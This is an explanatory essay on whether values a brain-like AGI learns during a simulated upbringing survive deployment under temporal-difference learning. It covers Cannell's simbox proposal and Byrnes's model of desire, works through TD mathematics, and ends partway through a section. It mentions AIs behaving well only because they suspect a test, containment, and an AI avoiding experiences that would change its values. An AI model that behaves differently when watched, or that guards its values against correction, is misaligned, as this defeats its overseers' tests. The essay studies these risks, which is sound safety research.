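# Do values learned in simulation last? How temporal-difference learning re-fits them to real-world reward

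## What is a learned value, and why would anyone teach it in a simulation?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which machines learn through trial and error, and also a theory of how animals do. In the basic set-up, which Mark Humphrys describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a learner senses a world and acts in it, and a reward function gives it numeric rewards and punishments based on the consequences of its actions. With practice it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. It also develops something that looks much like values, because it treats some situations as worth seeking and others as worth avoiding, and nobody programmed most of these preferences by hand.

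Some AI safety researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do) could well be a learner of this kind, with learning algorithms like those a human brain uses within a lifetime. They call this hypothetical system brain-like AGI. If its values depend on its experiences, developers could try to make it safe through its upbringing. A simulated world is an obvious place to do this because an AI that turns out badly can do little damage there, but the values it learns might not last once it moves to the real world.

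Suppose engineers raise an AI in a simulated village. Lost or hungry travellers sometimes pass through, and the AI receives reward when it helps one. After thousands of these meetings, it goes out of its way to help strangers. Then the engineers connect it to the real world, where the strangers are different and the reward may be too. Will it still help strangers a year later?

### The parts of the learner

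Reward is the number the AI receives at a given moment, which its learning algorithm treats as the ground truth about how well things are going. The reward function is the fixed rule, in the code or in the brain, that turns a situation or a thought into reward.

Reward alone is a poor guide to action because it often comes late. Walking towards a lost traveller may bring no reward until the traveller is safely on the right road. So the learner needs to estimate future reward. The value function, or critic, is the learned part that estimates how much reward a situation, plan or thought will lead to. The valuation of a particular thing, such as stopping for a stranger, is the critic's current estimate for it.

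Two other parts also learn. The policy, or actor, selects actions. The world model predicts what will happen, for example that the ford will flood after rain or that a man who has not eaten since morning will accept bread. It learns from its prediction errors, not from reward. A learner with an actor and a critic is an actor-critic learner. If it also uses a world model to try out plans before acting, it is model-based as well.

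In one meeting, the AI sees a man standing at a crossroads. It considers walking over, asking where he is going, and leading him to the ford. The world model predicts the likely result, and the critic assigns the imagined plan a valuation. The AI compares this with the valuation of another plan, such as carrying on to market. Helping scores higher, so the AI walks over.

The man was heading north and had no use for the ford, so the learner corrects its world model. It also updates its valuation through temporal-difference (TD) learning. The algorithm adds any reward just received to the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, then subtracts the critic's old estimate. The difference is the TD error. If the old valuation was 5 and the new total is 3, the TD error is −2, and the algorithm moves the valuation part of the way down towards 3. In an actor-critic learner, the same error also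 raises or lowers the probability of making the same choice again.

So reward and prediction errors correct different parts of the learner. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, illustrates the difference in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant acquires a desire to do it again. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's world model but not their desires. Byrnes adds that such learning can still change what a person does, since decisions depend on expectations as well as desires.

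That condition matters for the village AI. It might stop helping strangers because its critic no longer rates helping highly, or because its world model has learned that most real strangers would rather find their own way. Its behavior would look much the same in both cases, but only in the first would it have lost the value.

### Where the reward comes from

Programmers write a machine's reward function. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts he was still revising in 2026, Byrnes proposes where the brain's reward comes from. He divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, "learns from scratch", meaning that it starts with nothing useful, much like a neural network with random weights, and learns from experience. This part contains the world model, actor and critic. The other part, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, is mostly innate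 and centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies reward through built-in rules, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, along with various social drives. Reward from these built-in rules is called innate reward. Byrnes proposes that all human desires, even compassion and the love of justice, come directly or indirectly from it.

Byrnes defends that last step in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his announcement of a revised edition. One argument is that if the reward function of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that combines reinforcement learning with planning, always returns zero, the program will produce random outputs forever and never start pursuing justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression. A third is Hume's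 law, the thesis that statements about what is cannot by themselves imply a statement about what ought to be.

These points differ in strength. The MuZero point is solid, but it shows only that an algorithm of this type needs reward from somewhere, not where a human brain keeps it. The rodent findings are suggestive, and Byrnes says he expects them to extend to humans but doesn't present this as a result. He also grants that not everyone believes Hume's law.

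The theory is contested, and Byrnes offers what he calls a caricature of who stands where. Randall O'Reilly and other computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition would probably endorse most of it, as would Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who distinguish an old brain from a new one. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program. These opponents would probably deny that the cortex starts from nothing. Christian, Nasvytis and colleagues raise a separate objection, that reinforcement learning is a powerful model of animal learning in brief, controlled experiments but does not readily explain how behaviour develops over a whole lifetime. They propose an agent with two learning systems, one that learns within a single life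 and one that learns across lives. An upbringing shapes behaviour over that longer timescale, so their objection should concern anyone who wants to explain upbringing by TD learning alone.

The dispute matters less for the AI itself, though. If programmers build a machine whose critic starts out random and learns by TD errors, reward will shape its valuations whatever turns out to be true of the cortex. The dispute does affect how much we can infer about such a machine from evidence in animals and humans, and how likely anyone is to build one by copying the brain.

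In reinforcement learning, an inner feeling can be reward as much as food is, so the word does not mean payment or praise from outside. *Value Internalization* (2024) gives the examples of people feeling a warm glow when they are altruistic and taking pride in their work when nobody is watching. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that a child's reward function is in the child's head, where the parents have no direct access to it. They praise the child perhaps a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not even like the praise. But a defiant thought that the child finds rewarding in itself might bring reward 3,000 times a day, always for exactly that thought.

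So we need to know what was in the village AI's reward function. Perhaps the code gave a reward whenever the village records showed that a traveller had been helped. Or perhaps it included something like the "Sympathy Reward" that Byrnes describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which is positive when one thinks that someone, usually a friend, is feeling pleasure and negative when one thinks they are feeling the opposite. Two AIs trained with these different reward functions could behave identically throughout their time in the village, then differ sharply once the village records are gone.

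### Three things people call a value

The word "value" covers at least three things in this subject, and arguments about whether values last tend to slide between them.

In the technical sense, a value is a number, the critic's estimate of the reward that will follow from stopping for a stranger. In the everyday sense, a value is closer to a standing desire. The AI wants strangers to be all right, makes plans to help them, and drops plans that would leave them stranded. In the moral sense, a value is a principle, such as "one ought to help strangers", that a person can state, defend, and follow even when doing so is against their interests.

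Byrnes connects the first two through valence, the snap reaction that a thing is good or bad. In his model, the critic assigns a valence to each thought that comes to mind, and the thought persists and guides behaviour if its valence is good enough. Wanting something roughly means that the thought of it has a strongly positive valence. He can therefore describe TD learning as the algorithm that updates desires, and speak of installing a desire in an AI by editing its critic.

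Reward shapes what people want, but Byrnes is careful not to say that people want whatever they believe will bring them reward. To predict whether Carol will take cocaine, he says to ask whether the thought "I'm going to do cocaine" is appealing or aversive to her when it pops into her head. Whether cocaine would in fact bring her reward is a separate question, and so is whether she expects it to. Similarly, the village AI can stop for a traveller without calculating its own future reward, because past reward has given the thought of stopping a good valence.

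Moral principles fit Byrnes's general theory less neatly. In the comments on his *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reader brings up a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death rather than give up a secret. Talking would end the pain, but he chooses enormous negative reward for something he values. The reader suggests, as a partial explanation, that evolution hard-wired some of human motivation to work like a utility maximizer, an agent that ranks whole states or histories of the world. The ranking would be learned somehow, perhaps partly through social pressure. Byrnes's theory would have to trace the prisoner's loyalty back to innate reward less directly, through pride or through what his comrades would think of him. The case is a reason to be wary of assuming that a principle gives way as soon as the immediate reward turns against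 it, though it does not refute the theory.

The argument about simulated upbringing concerns the first two senses, the critic's estimate and the desire that, on Byrnes's account, depends on it. It applies to moral principles only to the extent that their influence on action depends on valuations. A principle is also a piece of knowledge, and knowledge belongs to the world model, which reward does not train. So the village AI could still remember that one ought to help strangers, and explain why the villagers thought so, long after the thought of helping had stopped motivating it.

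### Raising an AI in a simbox

Jacob Cannell, who writes about deep learning and the brain, published the fullest version of the proposal in September 2022. His essay is titled *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, or "LOVE in a simbox" (simulation sandbox) for short. Cannell's engineering case for it is that nobody tests nuclear weapons in reality any more, carmakers also test in simulation, and AGI is probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons or cars.

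The worlds Cannell has in mind resemble open-ended survival games. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, an intermediate one might look like Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be full fantasy worlds in which magic takes the place of technology. The AIs are born in the simulation and generally die there. They grow up without the concept of a computer or a simulation, partly for containment and partly to keep the test valid, since an AI that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well. Similarly, an AI that believes in judgement after death might be kind for the sake of the afterlife, so Cannell wants worlds whose religions do not promise rewards for altruism.

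Cannell's agents begin with a selfish drive rather than with kindness. He calls this drive empowerment, meaning broadly the drive to gain control over one's future, including through curiosity, and he thinks no intelligence can develop without it. As the agents deal with others, they learn to predict them, and to do that well they must learn what the others want. Cannell expects them to learn this without being specifically trained to. The hard part is making the AI care about what others want, which in his terms means building the learned model of other agents' interests into the AI's own utility function.

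For the wiring, Cannell borrows a method he attributes to evolution, "correlation-guided proxy matching". A newborn has a crude innate face detector, hardly better than a smiley-face detector. It responds at roughly the same times as the far better detector that the cortex gradually learns, and this correlation lets innate circuits locate the learned detector and connect to it. Engineers could do the same, or they could use debugging tools to find the relevant circuit in an early AI and reuse it as the proxy in later ones. If this works, the AI changes from selfish to altruistic by the end of its development. Cannell admits that the timing is tricky. If the change comes too early, the AI learns poorly or understands others badly, and if it comes too late, the result is a powerful selfish agent.

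Human judges then score the AIs for altruism, using tools to inspect their thoughts, but never feed the scores back into the simulation as a learning signal. The most elaborate simulation ends with one agent winning supreme power. That agent must choose between giving up its life to resurrect and empower everyone else and keeping the power forever, to everyone else's detriment.

Cannell writes that the tests evaluate agent architectures, "not so much individual agents". He expects the scheme to require one additional final training run outside the box, or possibly less with transfer learning, which means reusing parts of what an earlier network learned. On this plan, the village AI stays in the simulation, and engineers use its design to train a new AI in the real world, whose values form there from the start. But Cannell also allows for some agents to be transferred. Most would pass little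 or nothing to the outside, while "full transfer" is reserved for those whose strategic benefit is high enough relative to the risk. In one passage, he imagines an aligned AGI "graduating" from a simbox.

An argument that learned values fade therefore applies directly to an agent that graduates from the simulation into the real world. It applies to the transfer-learning version to the extent that the reused parts include valuations. It applies less to the fresh-training version, where the concern is whether the simulation was a good test, since a design that produced altruists in the village may not produce them under real-world conditions.

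If Cannell's wiring step puts concern for others into the utility function, and it stays there, that concern is closer to a change in the reward function than to something the critic has learned. It would then still produce reward in the real world.

### Learning that does not stop

Cannell opens his discussion of value learning with the Jesuit saying about having the child for the first seven years and giving back the man. Byrnes calls the view of growing up that this saying suggests "learn-then-get-stuck", and thinks it is mostly wrong. He prefers "RL with continuous learning", in which people keep settling into whatever patterns suit their reward function in their current surroundings, first around parents, then around friends, and later as adults in society. He accepts that some things do get stuck, certainly regional accents and sometimes childhood phobias. Cannell expects the matching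 of innate to learned circuits to have a critical window in development, and cites imprinting as an example of what happens when early experience goes wrong.

Large language models make the Jesuit picture feel natural. A company trains a model, then freezes its weights and serves the frozen copy to the public. A conversation changes what the model is processing at that moment but not its weights, so whatever training put into them stays there until someone trains the model again.

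*The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems* (Pisupati and Niv, 2022) describes how humans and other animals keep accumulating knowledge throughout their lives, and frames the problem as adapting to change while retaining what is already known. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn in the same way. He rules out turning off the learning of the world model, because an AGI has to keep finding out how the world works to get anything important done. Turning off the updating of desires, at least in some situations, seems less crazy to him, but somebody would have to design that in, because both kinds of learning run all the time by default.

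For the village AI, this means that graduation doesn't change the learning algorithm. TD errors keep adjusting its valuation of helping strangers by the same rule, but the reward now comes from helping real strangers instead of simulated ones. In the village, the valuation held steady because it matched the reward, so the errors averaged out to about zero. It will stay about the same if helping real strangers brings as much reward, but if it brings less, the errors will become negative on average and the valuation will start to fall. We can call this change re-fitting, which means the movement of a learned valuation towards what current reward implies after the reward or the surroundings have changed.

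How far the learned value falls depends on experience. An AI that never meets another stranger gets no direct evidence about helping them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about heritability makes the general point that the space of possible rewards is very large, and that a learner might need more than a lifetime to reach a given part of it, even if it could in principle reach any part. But engineers could not count on a value that lasts only because nothing has disturbed it, at least not in an AI that acts in the world.

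The claim is that if a brain-like AGI keeps learning after its simulated upbringing, TD errors will re-fit its valuations to the reward it now receives, so a value learned in simulation will last only where real-world reward supports it. Skills learned in simulation will fade more slowly, as long as they stay useful.

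## How does temporal-difference learning replace an old valuation?

The rule that would re-fit the village AI's valuations fits on one line. Each time the learner moves from one situation to the next, it makes this change:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state, or situation, that the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received along the way. V(s) is the critic's valuation of s, and the arrow means that the right-hand side becomes the new valuation. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The square brackets hold the TD error, which is the target, r + γV(s′), minus the old valuation. Neuroscientists have linked the TD error to the firing of dopamine neurons. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once. With α = 0.1, the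 valuation moves a tenth of the way to the target.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, writes the rule with an extra symbol that equals 1 for the situation just visited and 0 for every other. So a learner that keeps its valuations in a table, with one entry per situation, changes only the entry for the situation it just visited. The rule does not record where the old valuation came from, so the learner treats it the same way whether it came from ten visits or ten million, simulated or real.

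### One meeting at a time

In the simplest case, each meeting with a stranger is a single step. The AI stops to help, receives a reward r, and the episode ends, so γV(s′) is zero. The rule shrinks to V ← V + α(r − V), or equivalently V ← (1 − α)V + αr. Subtracting r from both sides shows that each visit multiplies the gap between the valuation and the reward by (1 − α). After n visits with the same reward, a valuation that started at V₀ has become

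Vₙ = r + (1 − α)ⁿ(V₀ − r)

The starting value's influence therefore fades geometrically. It never quite reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to matter.

Say the AI learned in the village to value helping at 1, but helping real strangers brings a reward of only 0.2, and α is 0.1. On the first real meeting the TD error is −0.8, so the valuation drops by 0.08 to 0.92. On the second the error is −0.72, and the valuation drops to about 0.85. It reaches about 0.58 after 7 meetings, 0.28 after 22 and 0.21 after 44. The gap between the valuation and the real reward halves roughly every 6.6 meetings. With α = 0.01 it would take about 69 meetings to halve, but the valuation would still approach 0.2.

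If helping a real stranger still brings a reward of 1, every error is zero and the valuation stays where it is.

Now let the reward be 1 on about one visit in five and 0 on the rest. The average reward is again 0.2, and on average the valuation follows the same path down, but it doesn't settle on a fixed number. A rewarded visit raises a valuation of 0.2 to 0.28, while an unrewarded visit lowers it by a tenth of its current value. If the rewarded visits come at random, the valuation keeps fluctuating around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

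And if the AI never meets another stranger, there is no update, and the valuation stays at 1 indefinitely.

An outdated valuation can persist because the AI's valuations partly determine which states it visits. Suppose the AI can either help a stranger or carry on to market, which it values at 0.5, and it always picks the option with the higher valuation. After ten disappointing meetings, its valuation of helping is about 0.48, so it starts walking past strangers. Without further visits, that valuation stays the same. The critic still rates helping more than twice as highly as real reward warrants, but the AI helps nobody. If helping later became more rewarding, the AI would not find out unless it sometimes tried an option that looked worse. Many reinforcement learning programs do this by occasionally choosing at random.

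By the same reasoning, aversions should outlast attractions, because an AI tries the options it overrates and so corrects their values, but avoids the ones it underrates. Suppose the AI learned in the village to value stealing at −1, and stealing in the real world would bring a reward of 0.5. If it never steals, it never receives the TD error that would raise this valuation. Even if it sometimes stole at random, it would take eleven thefts at α = 0.1 to bring the valuation above zero. This is mildly encouraging for teaching prohibitions in a simulation, though it assumes that the AI learns about stealing only by stealing.

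### How the correction travels backwards

The meeting can also be split into two steps. The AI first walks over to the stranger, which brings no reward, and then helps, which brings a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode. Both steps have a valuation of 1 from the village, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

In the first real meeting, walking over produces no error at all, because it leads to a situation that the critic still values at 1. Only the valuation of helping falls, to 0.92. In the second meeting, walking over has a target of 0.92, so its valuation finally moves, though only to 0.992. The earlier step keeps lagging behind the later one:

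| Real meetings | Valuation of helping | Valuation of walking over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 22 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 44 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Each extra step between a state and its reward delays the first correction to that state's value by one more encounter. A value at the start of a long plan could therefore persist long after the reward is gone.

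Byrnes doubts that brains have this problem. He points out that if the correction moved back 0.3 seconds at a time, a person would need to go on about ten million holidays before they could plan one a month ahead. He thinks brains avoid this because some thoughts last. A person has the thought "I'm getting lunch" both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite of the sandwich. Since the critic assesses thoughts, a single update at the first bite also changes its assessment on the bus. Similarly, if the village AI has the thought "I'm helping this stranger" from the moment it sets off, a poor reward at the end corrects the valuation of the whole plan at once. On this account, the lag in the table would mostly disappear in a brain-like learner, and unsupported plans would lose their appeal sooner.

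### What the convergence proofs cover

The fading formula assumes one situation and a constant reward. Real experience has many situations, with random transitions between them. Under certain conditions, TD learning still provably arrives at the valuations that current reward implies.

Sutton proved the first such result in 1988. It applies to processes that are certain to end eventually, and to a critic that computes each valuation as a weighted sum of the situation's features. No situation's features may be a weighted sum of other situations' features. If α is small enough, the critic's expected valuations converge to the true expected outcomes from any initial weights. Weights learned in a simulation therefore lead to the same expected valuations as weights of zero. In the proof, the initial weights appear only in a term that includes the nth power of a matrix, and Sutton shows that this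 power shrinks to zero as n grows, much as (1 − α)ⁿ does. The proof doesn't cover situations that the learner has no chance of visiting. Sutton also notes that the valuations themselves keep varying around their averages with recent experience.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a stronger result for processes that run forever. The valuations themselves converge, with probability one, if three main conditions hold:

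- Every situation keeps recurring, with a stable long-run frequency.
- The critic's features are linearly independent, so that none is a combination of the others.
- The step sizes never increase, and they add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

The step sizes must together be large enough to overcome any starting point, but they must also shrink fast enough for the random variation to die away. If engineers halved the step size after every real visit, starting from 0.1, the steps would add up to only 0.2, and the village AI's valuation would never fall below about 0.85. A critic that weights all its visits equally uses a step size of 1/n on its nth visit, which meets both requirements. But if it had already made 1,000 visits in the village, it would need another 1,000 in the real world to get halfway, from 1 to 0.6. So a value can last a very long time even if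 it is proven to disappear eventually.

A constant step size α violates the second half of the convergence condition, so the valuation never fully settles and instead tracks recent reward. Tracking can be an advantage even when the environment doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* presents a simple, unchanging problem in which a learner that tracks the current best solution outperforms any learner that converges, and shows the same advantage for TD learning in computer Go. Designers may therefore have a reason to keep α from shrinking even in a stable world, and a stronger reason in the real world, which changes.

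The proofs also assume a fixed policy. TD learning estimates how much reward will follow given how the learner behaves, so the correct estimate changes when the behaviour does. Q-learning, a related method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, partly avoids this problem because its target assumes that the learner will choose the best next action, whatever it actually does. Zhang used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that, under a fixed policy, Q-learning converges to the optimal action values and linear TD converges to its own limit. Such checks are useful because peer review can miss errors. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed convergence result for one family of actor-critic learners that turned out to be wrong, as its own erratum suggests.

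An AI acting in the real world would violate most of these conditions. Its policy would change along with its valuations, the world would change too, and many situations would never recur. The theorems therefore can't guarantee that the village AI's valuations will reach any particular number. They do support the weaker conclusion that each visit moves the valuation towards the current target, and that the starting valuation has no lasting effect of its own if there are enough visits and the steps are large enough.

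### Old values as a head start

A starting value can still influence learning a good deal before it fades. The clearest account of this influence comes from work on shaping, which means giving a learner extra reward for making progress. Careless shaping can backfire, because the learner may pursue the bonuses and neglect the task. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a safe method, which assigns each situation a potential Φ(s), like a height on a map, and adds a bonus F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. The learner gains no net benefit from going round in a circle, and any policy that is optimal with the bonuses is also optimal without them.

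Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners that have the same sequence of experiences. One receives the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from situation s to s′. The other receives no bonuses, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its action values in each situation s. He proved that the two make the same changes to their action values at every step, because the added starting values contribute the same amount to the second learner's TD error as the bonus does to the first's.

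The worked example shows this. The AI from the village starts at 1, and its first real meeting moves its valuation by −0.08. A blank AI starts at 0 and receives shaping rewards from a potential of 1 for the stranger situation and 0 for the end of the episode. When it helps, it gets the real reward of 0.2 and a shaping reward of 0 − 1, so its target is −0.8 and its valuation also moves by −0.08. The two valuations eventually settle at 0.2 and −0.8, still 1 apart.

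Wiewiora's second theorem extends the result to behaviour. The two learners will choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on the differences between their action values in a given situation, as they do under almost all common policies.

So a valuation carried over from simulation works like a set of bonuses that cancel out. It can draw the AI towards situations that the village taught it to value and affect what it tries first, but it doesn't change which policy is best under real reward. Wiewiora's result doesn't cover a preference for helping a stranger over walking past, because that preference is a difference between two action values, and Φ(s) is the same for every action in a situation. The convergence of Q-learning does cover it, provided that the AI keeps trying both actions.

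*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) argues that initial values and shaping have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", in particular that both learners see the same sequence of samples. This objection seems too harsh for a learner that stores its values in a table. If both learners choose each action with the same probability after the same history, they are equally likely to have any given history. The objection is stronger for a learner that can't represent every situation separately, and Wiewiora leaves continuous situations to future research.

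A temporary head start can have permanent effects because it influences what the learner discovers. Wiewiora notes that when the task is to reach a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. With optimistic values in a deterministic world, the time grows only polynomially. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on a 25-by-25 grid in which the shaping potential was the true optimal value of each square. The speed of learning still depended on the initial action values. Similarly, the village AI might discover a kind of help that brings high real reward and that a blank AI would never have tried. Real reward would then sustain that part of its upbringing.

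### When one correction changes many valuations

A brain-like critic would work more like a neural network than a table, computing valuations from features that many situations share. So when the AI learns from the situations it visits, the valuations of situations it never visits can change too.

In the linear version of TD learning, the critic stores a list of weights w, and the update is

w ← w + α × (TD error) × x(s)

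where x(s) is the list of features of situation s. Since other situations use the same weights, their valuations move too. The valuation of another situation u changes by α times the TD error times the overlap between x(s) and x(u). To get the overlap, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose the critic has three features. One is present for anyone who needs help, another only for lost hikers, and the third only for elderly neighbours. A hiker is then (1, 1, 0) and a neighbour is (1, 0, 1). A hiker's overlap with another hiker is 2 and with a neighbour is 1, so each correction to the valuation of helping hikers moves the valuation of helping neighbours half as far. If both valuations start at 1 and the AI meets only hikers and gets a reward of 0.2 for helping each one, its valuation of helping hikers falls to 0.2 and its valuation of helping neighbours falls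 to 0.6.

So a network protects the values of unvisited situations much less than a table does. For instance, the village AI's aversion to stealing could weaken because the AI was rewarded for a milder form of dishonesty.

Sharing can also preserve a value that real rewards don't support. If helping neighbours brings a real reward of 1, regular meetings with neighbours will slow the decline in the value of helping hikers. The critic can eventually learn the right valuation for each with the features above, but without the two that distinguish hikers from neighbours, it has a single valuation for everybody. This settles at the average reward, weighted by how often each kind of meeting occurs. If the two are equally common, the valuation of helping a hiker settles at 0.6, three times what the reward supports. Some error remains whenever the features can't represent the right valuations, but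 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that simple TD learning ends up with an overall error at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best fit its features allow, or about 2.3 times when γ is 0.9. A capable AGI would presumably be good at telling situations apart, so values that persist because the critic can't distinguish two cases would probably not last long.

The linear proofs no longer apply to a multi-layer network, because its features change as it learns. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct a nonlinear critic whose valuations grow without limit under TD learning. Because the example is somewhat contrived, they treat it as a reason for caution rather than a reason to avoid nonlinear critics, and they leave open whether standard neural networks can fail in the same way. They also show that even a linear critic can diverge if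 it trains on situations more or less often than they naturally occur, as a learner that replays selected memories might. Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn, which would slow re-fitting. The mathematics therefore helps predict how corrections spread in a network, but it doesn't establish where the valuations end up.

### When no reward comes at all

Real strangers may bring the AI no reward. If this counts as a reward of zero, the valuation in the one-step example falls from 1 to 0.48 after 7 visits and to 0.10 after 22. Byrnes, however, thinks that brains don't treat the absence of reward as a reward of zero.

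His model starts with a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to predict what a signal will be a fraction of a second later, say 0.3 seconds. He then connects its output back to its input for learning, so that the prediction helps determine the signal the circuit is learning to predict. There are two ways to make this connection.

In the "summation" version, the signal is the reward plus the predictor's own later output. This is essentially textbook TD learning, and the predictor learns to estimate the sum of future rewards.

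In the "switch" version, innate circuitry usually stays in "defer-to-predictor mode" and sends the predictor's output back as the signal. When it detects ground truth directly, it enters "override mode" and sends that instead. So the predictor learns to estimate the next override, however long it takes to arrive. Byrnes gives the example of being cold and going upstairs for a sweater. He gets no ground truth during the thirty seconds on the stairs, but the positive guess from the critic (the predictor in this example) keeps him walking. The sweater's warmth then triggers an override, which trains the critic to value the idea of fetching it.

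We can write V for the old output, V′ for the later one, r for the reward and R for an override. The summation target is r + V′, or r + γV′ with discounting. The switch target is R if there is an override and V′ if there isn't. When there is no reward or discounting, both targets equal V′, so the valuation falls only if V′ is lower than V.

Textbook TD learning usually adds two features that lower a valuation when no reward arrives. The end of an episode has a value of zero by convention, and future rewards are discounted. If the situation stays the same and no reward arrives, the target is γV, slightly less than V, so the valuation shrinks with each update. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, it falls by 0.1 percent per step and halves in about 690 steps.

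Byrnes's switch model has neither feature by default. While the AI keeps the same thought in mind and no override comes, the output returns unchanged, so the error is zero and the valuation stays the same. An absence of reward can still reduce the valuation in two ways.

The first is a change of thought. If the AI finishes helping and turns to something it values at 0.1, the new output becomes the target for the old one, and the valuation of helping moves towards 0.1. Byrnes doesn't think this happens every time. If a phone alarm interrupts somebody's maths homework, the alarm isn't evidence about whether taking the square root of both sides was a good idea. He proposes that the brain briefly sets its learning rate to zero at such moments, and calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages". If the AI had such an outage after every unrewarded meeting, those meetings wouldn't change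 its valuation of helping.

The second is an innate rule that treats a long wait as evidence against a prediction. Byrnes illustrates it with a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a boy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a ladder until the fear went away, which it suddenly did after about fifteen minutes. Byrnes thinks nothing happened for so long that an innate circuit overrode the fear and reset the body to calm, and that this override retrained the predictor. He hasn't shown that a similar circuit cancels unfulfilled hopes, but one could exist, and engineers could certainly build one.

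The two versions give these results for a valuation that starts at 1:

| What happens when the AI helps | Summation, with each meeting an episode | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.2 every time | Falls towards 0.2 | Falls towards 0.2 |
| Reward of 1 one time in five, otherwise nothing | Averages about 0.2 | Stays at 1 if outages follow the empty meetings |
| Never any reward, and outages follow | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 |
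| Never any reward, and no outages | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards the valuation of the next thought |
| Never any reward, and an innate rule overrides after a long wait | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards the override |

The second row shows the largest practical difference. A switch-type critic with outages learns how good the reward is when it comes, regardless of how often that happens, so occasional reward could keep a value at full strength. Adding outages to a summation-type critic would have much the same effect.

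The evidence for the switch model is thin. Byrnes's main argument is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad in retrospect as one that hurts for 20, though it should if the brain summed its rewards. He grants that a more complicated reward function could explain this within the summation model, and that probably neither version is exactly right. He says he has only worked through the circuit in his head, not simulated it. One commenter argues that the circuit need not hold steady while it defers to itself, because an output that oscillates every 0.3 seconds would also produce no error. Byrnes replies that if the input stays the same and the weights change slowly, the output must stay the same too.

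In both versions, a disappointing reward can lower a value. In the switch model, an override of 0.2 is treated as ground truth, and the valuation approaches it by the same geometric formula as before. So whether the village AI stays kind could depend on whether its reward function responds to an ordinary act of help with a small reward, responds with a negative one, or doesn't respond.

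## Which values taught in simulation would real-world reward support?

How long the village AI goes on helping strangers depends on the reward it gets for helping real ones. The full argument that its kindness will fade has five premises:

1. The AI goes on updating its critic after it leaves the simulation.
2. Each update moves a valuation towards the reward the AI receives now, wherever the old valuation came from.
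3. The AI keeps getting into situations that bear on the value it learned.
4. In those situations, real reward is lower than simulated reward was.
5. What the AI wants depends on its critic's valuations.

If all five hold, the AI will want to help strangers less and less, until its desire matches what real reward supports.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in one piece. Its parts come from Byrnes's account of desire, the mathematics of TD learning, and Cannell's idea that an agent might graduate from a simbox. Byrnes and Cannell came closest to it in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), where Byrnes sets out their disagreements and Cannell replies between the paragraphs. Byrnes calls simbox testing an excellent idea and wants people to start building the tools for it now, but he would use it only as extra protection on top of other reasons to expect good behaviour.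 He worries that a simulated world will differ from the real one in so many ways that the same training procedure could produce a well-meaning AI inside the simulation and a dangerous one outside it. For example, an AI that has never heard of computers is easier to contain, but Byrnes thinks the point at which it learns about computation is fraught with danger.

Cannell replies that people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 grew up in very different worlds but seem about equally well aligned, and that a useful alignment method should be at least as robust as a human brain. The history is disputable, since slavery was ordinary in much of the world in the year 0. More importantly, both groups grew up in the world they had to live in. An AI leaving simulation is more like someone who grew up in the year 0 and moved to 2000 at the age of thirty. And if people at both dates are about equally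 kind, a likely reason is that they have nearly the same innate reward function. That would suggest that kindness depends more on the reward function than on the details of upbringing, which is roughly what the argument claims.

Neither of them discusses what happens to the values of a single AI that moves from one world to the other and keeps learning.

A brain-like AGI would keep updating its critic by default, but engineers could make the first premise false by freezing the critic. The second premise has been proved for simple critics with a fixed policy. It is a reasonable expectation for a large neural network, unless the critic doesn't treat the absence of a reward signal as a reward of zero. The third fails if the AI takes a job in which it never meets strangers, or if it avoids an experience because it foresees that the experience would change what it wants. The last premise needs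 more discussion because the best-known objection concerns it. The fourth premise, that real reward is lower, varies most from one value to another.

### Two ways for reward to fall

The average reward for helping a stranger is

average reward = Σ P(outcome) × R(outcome)

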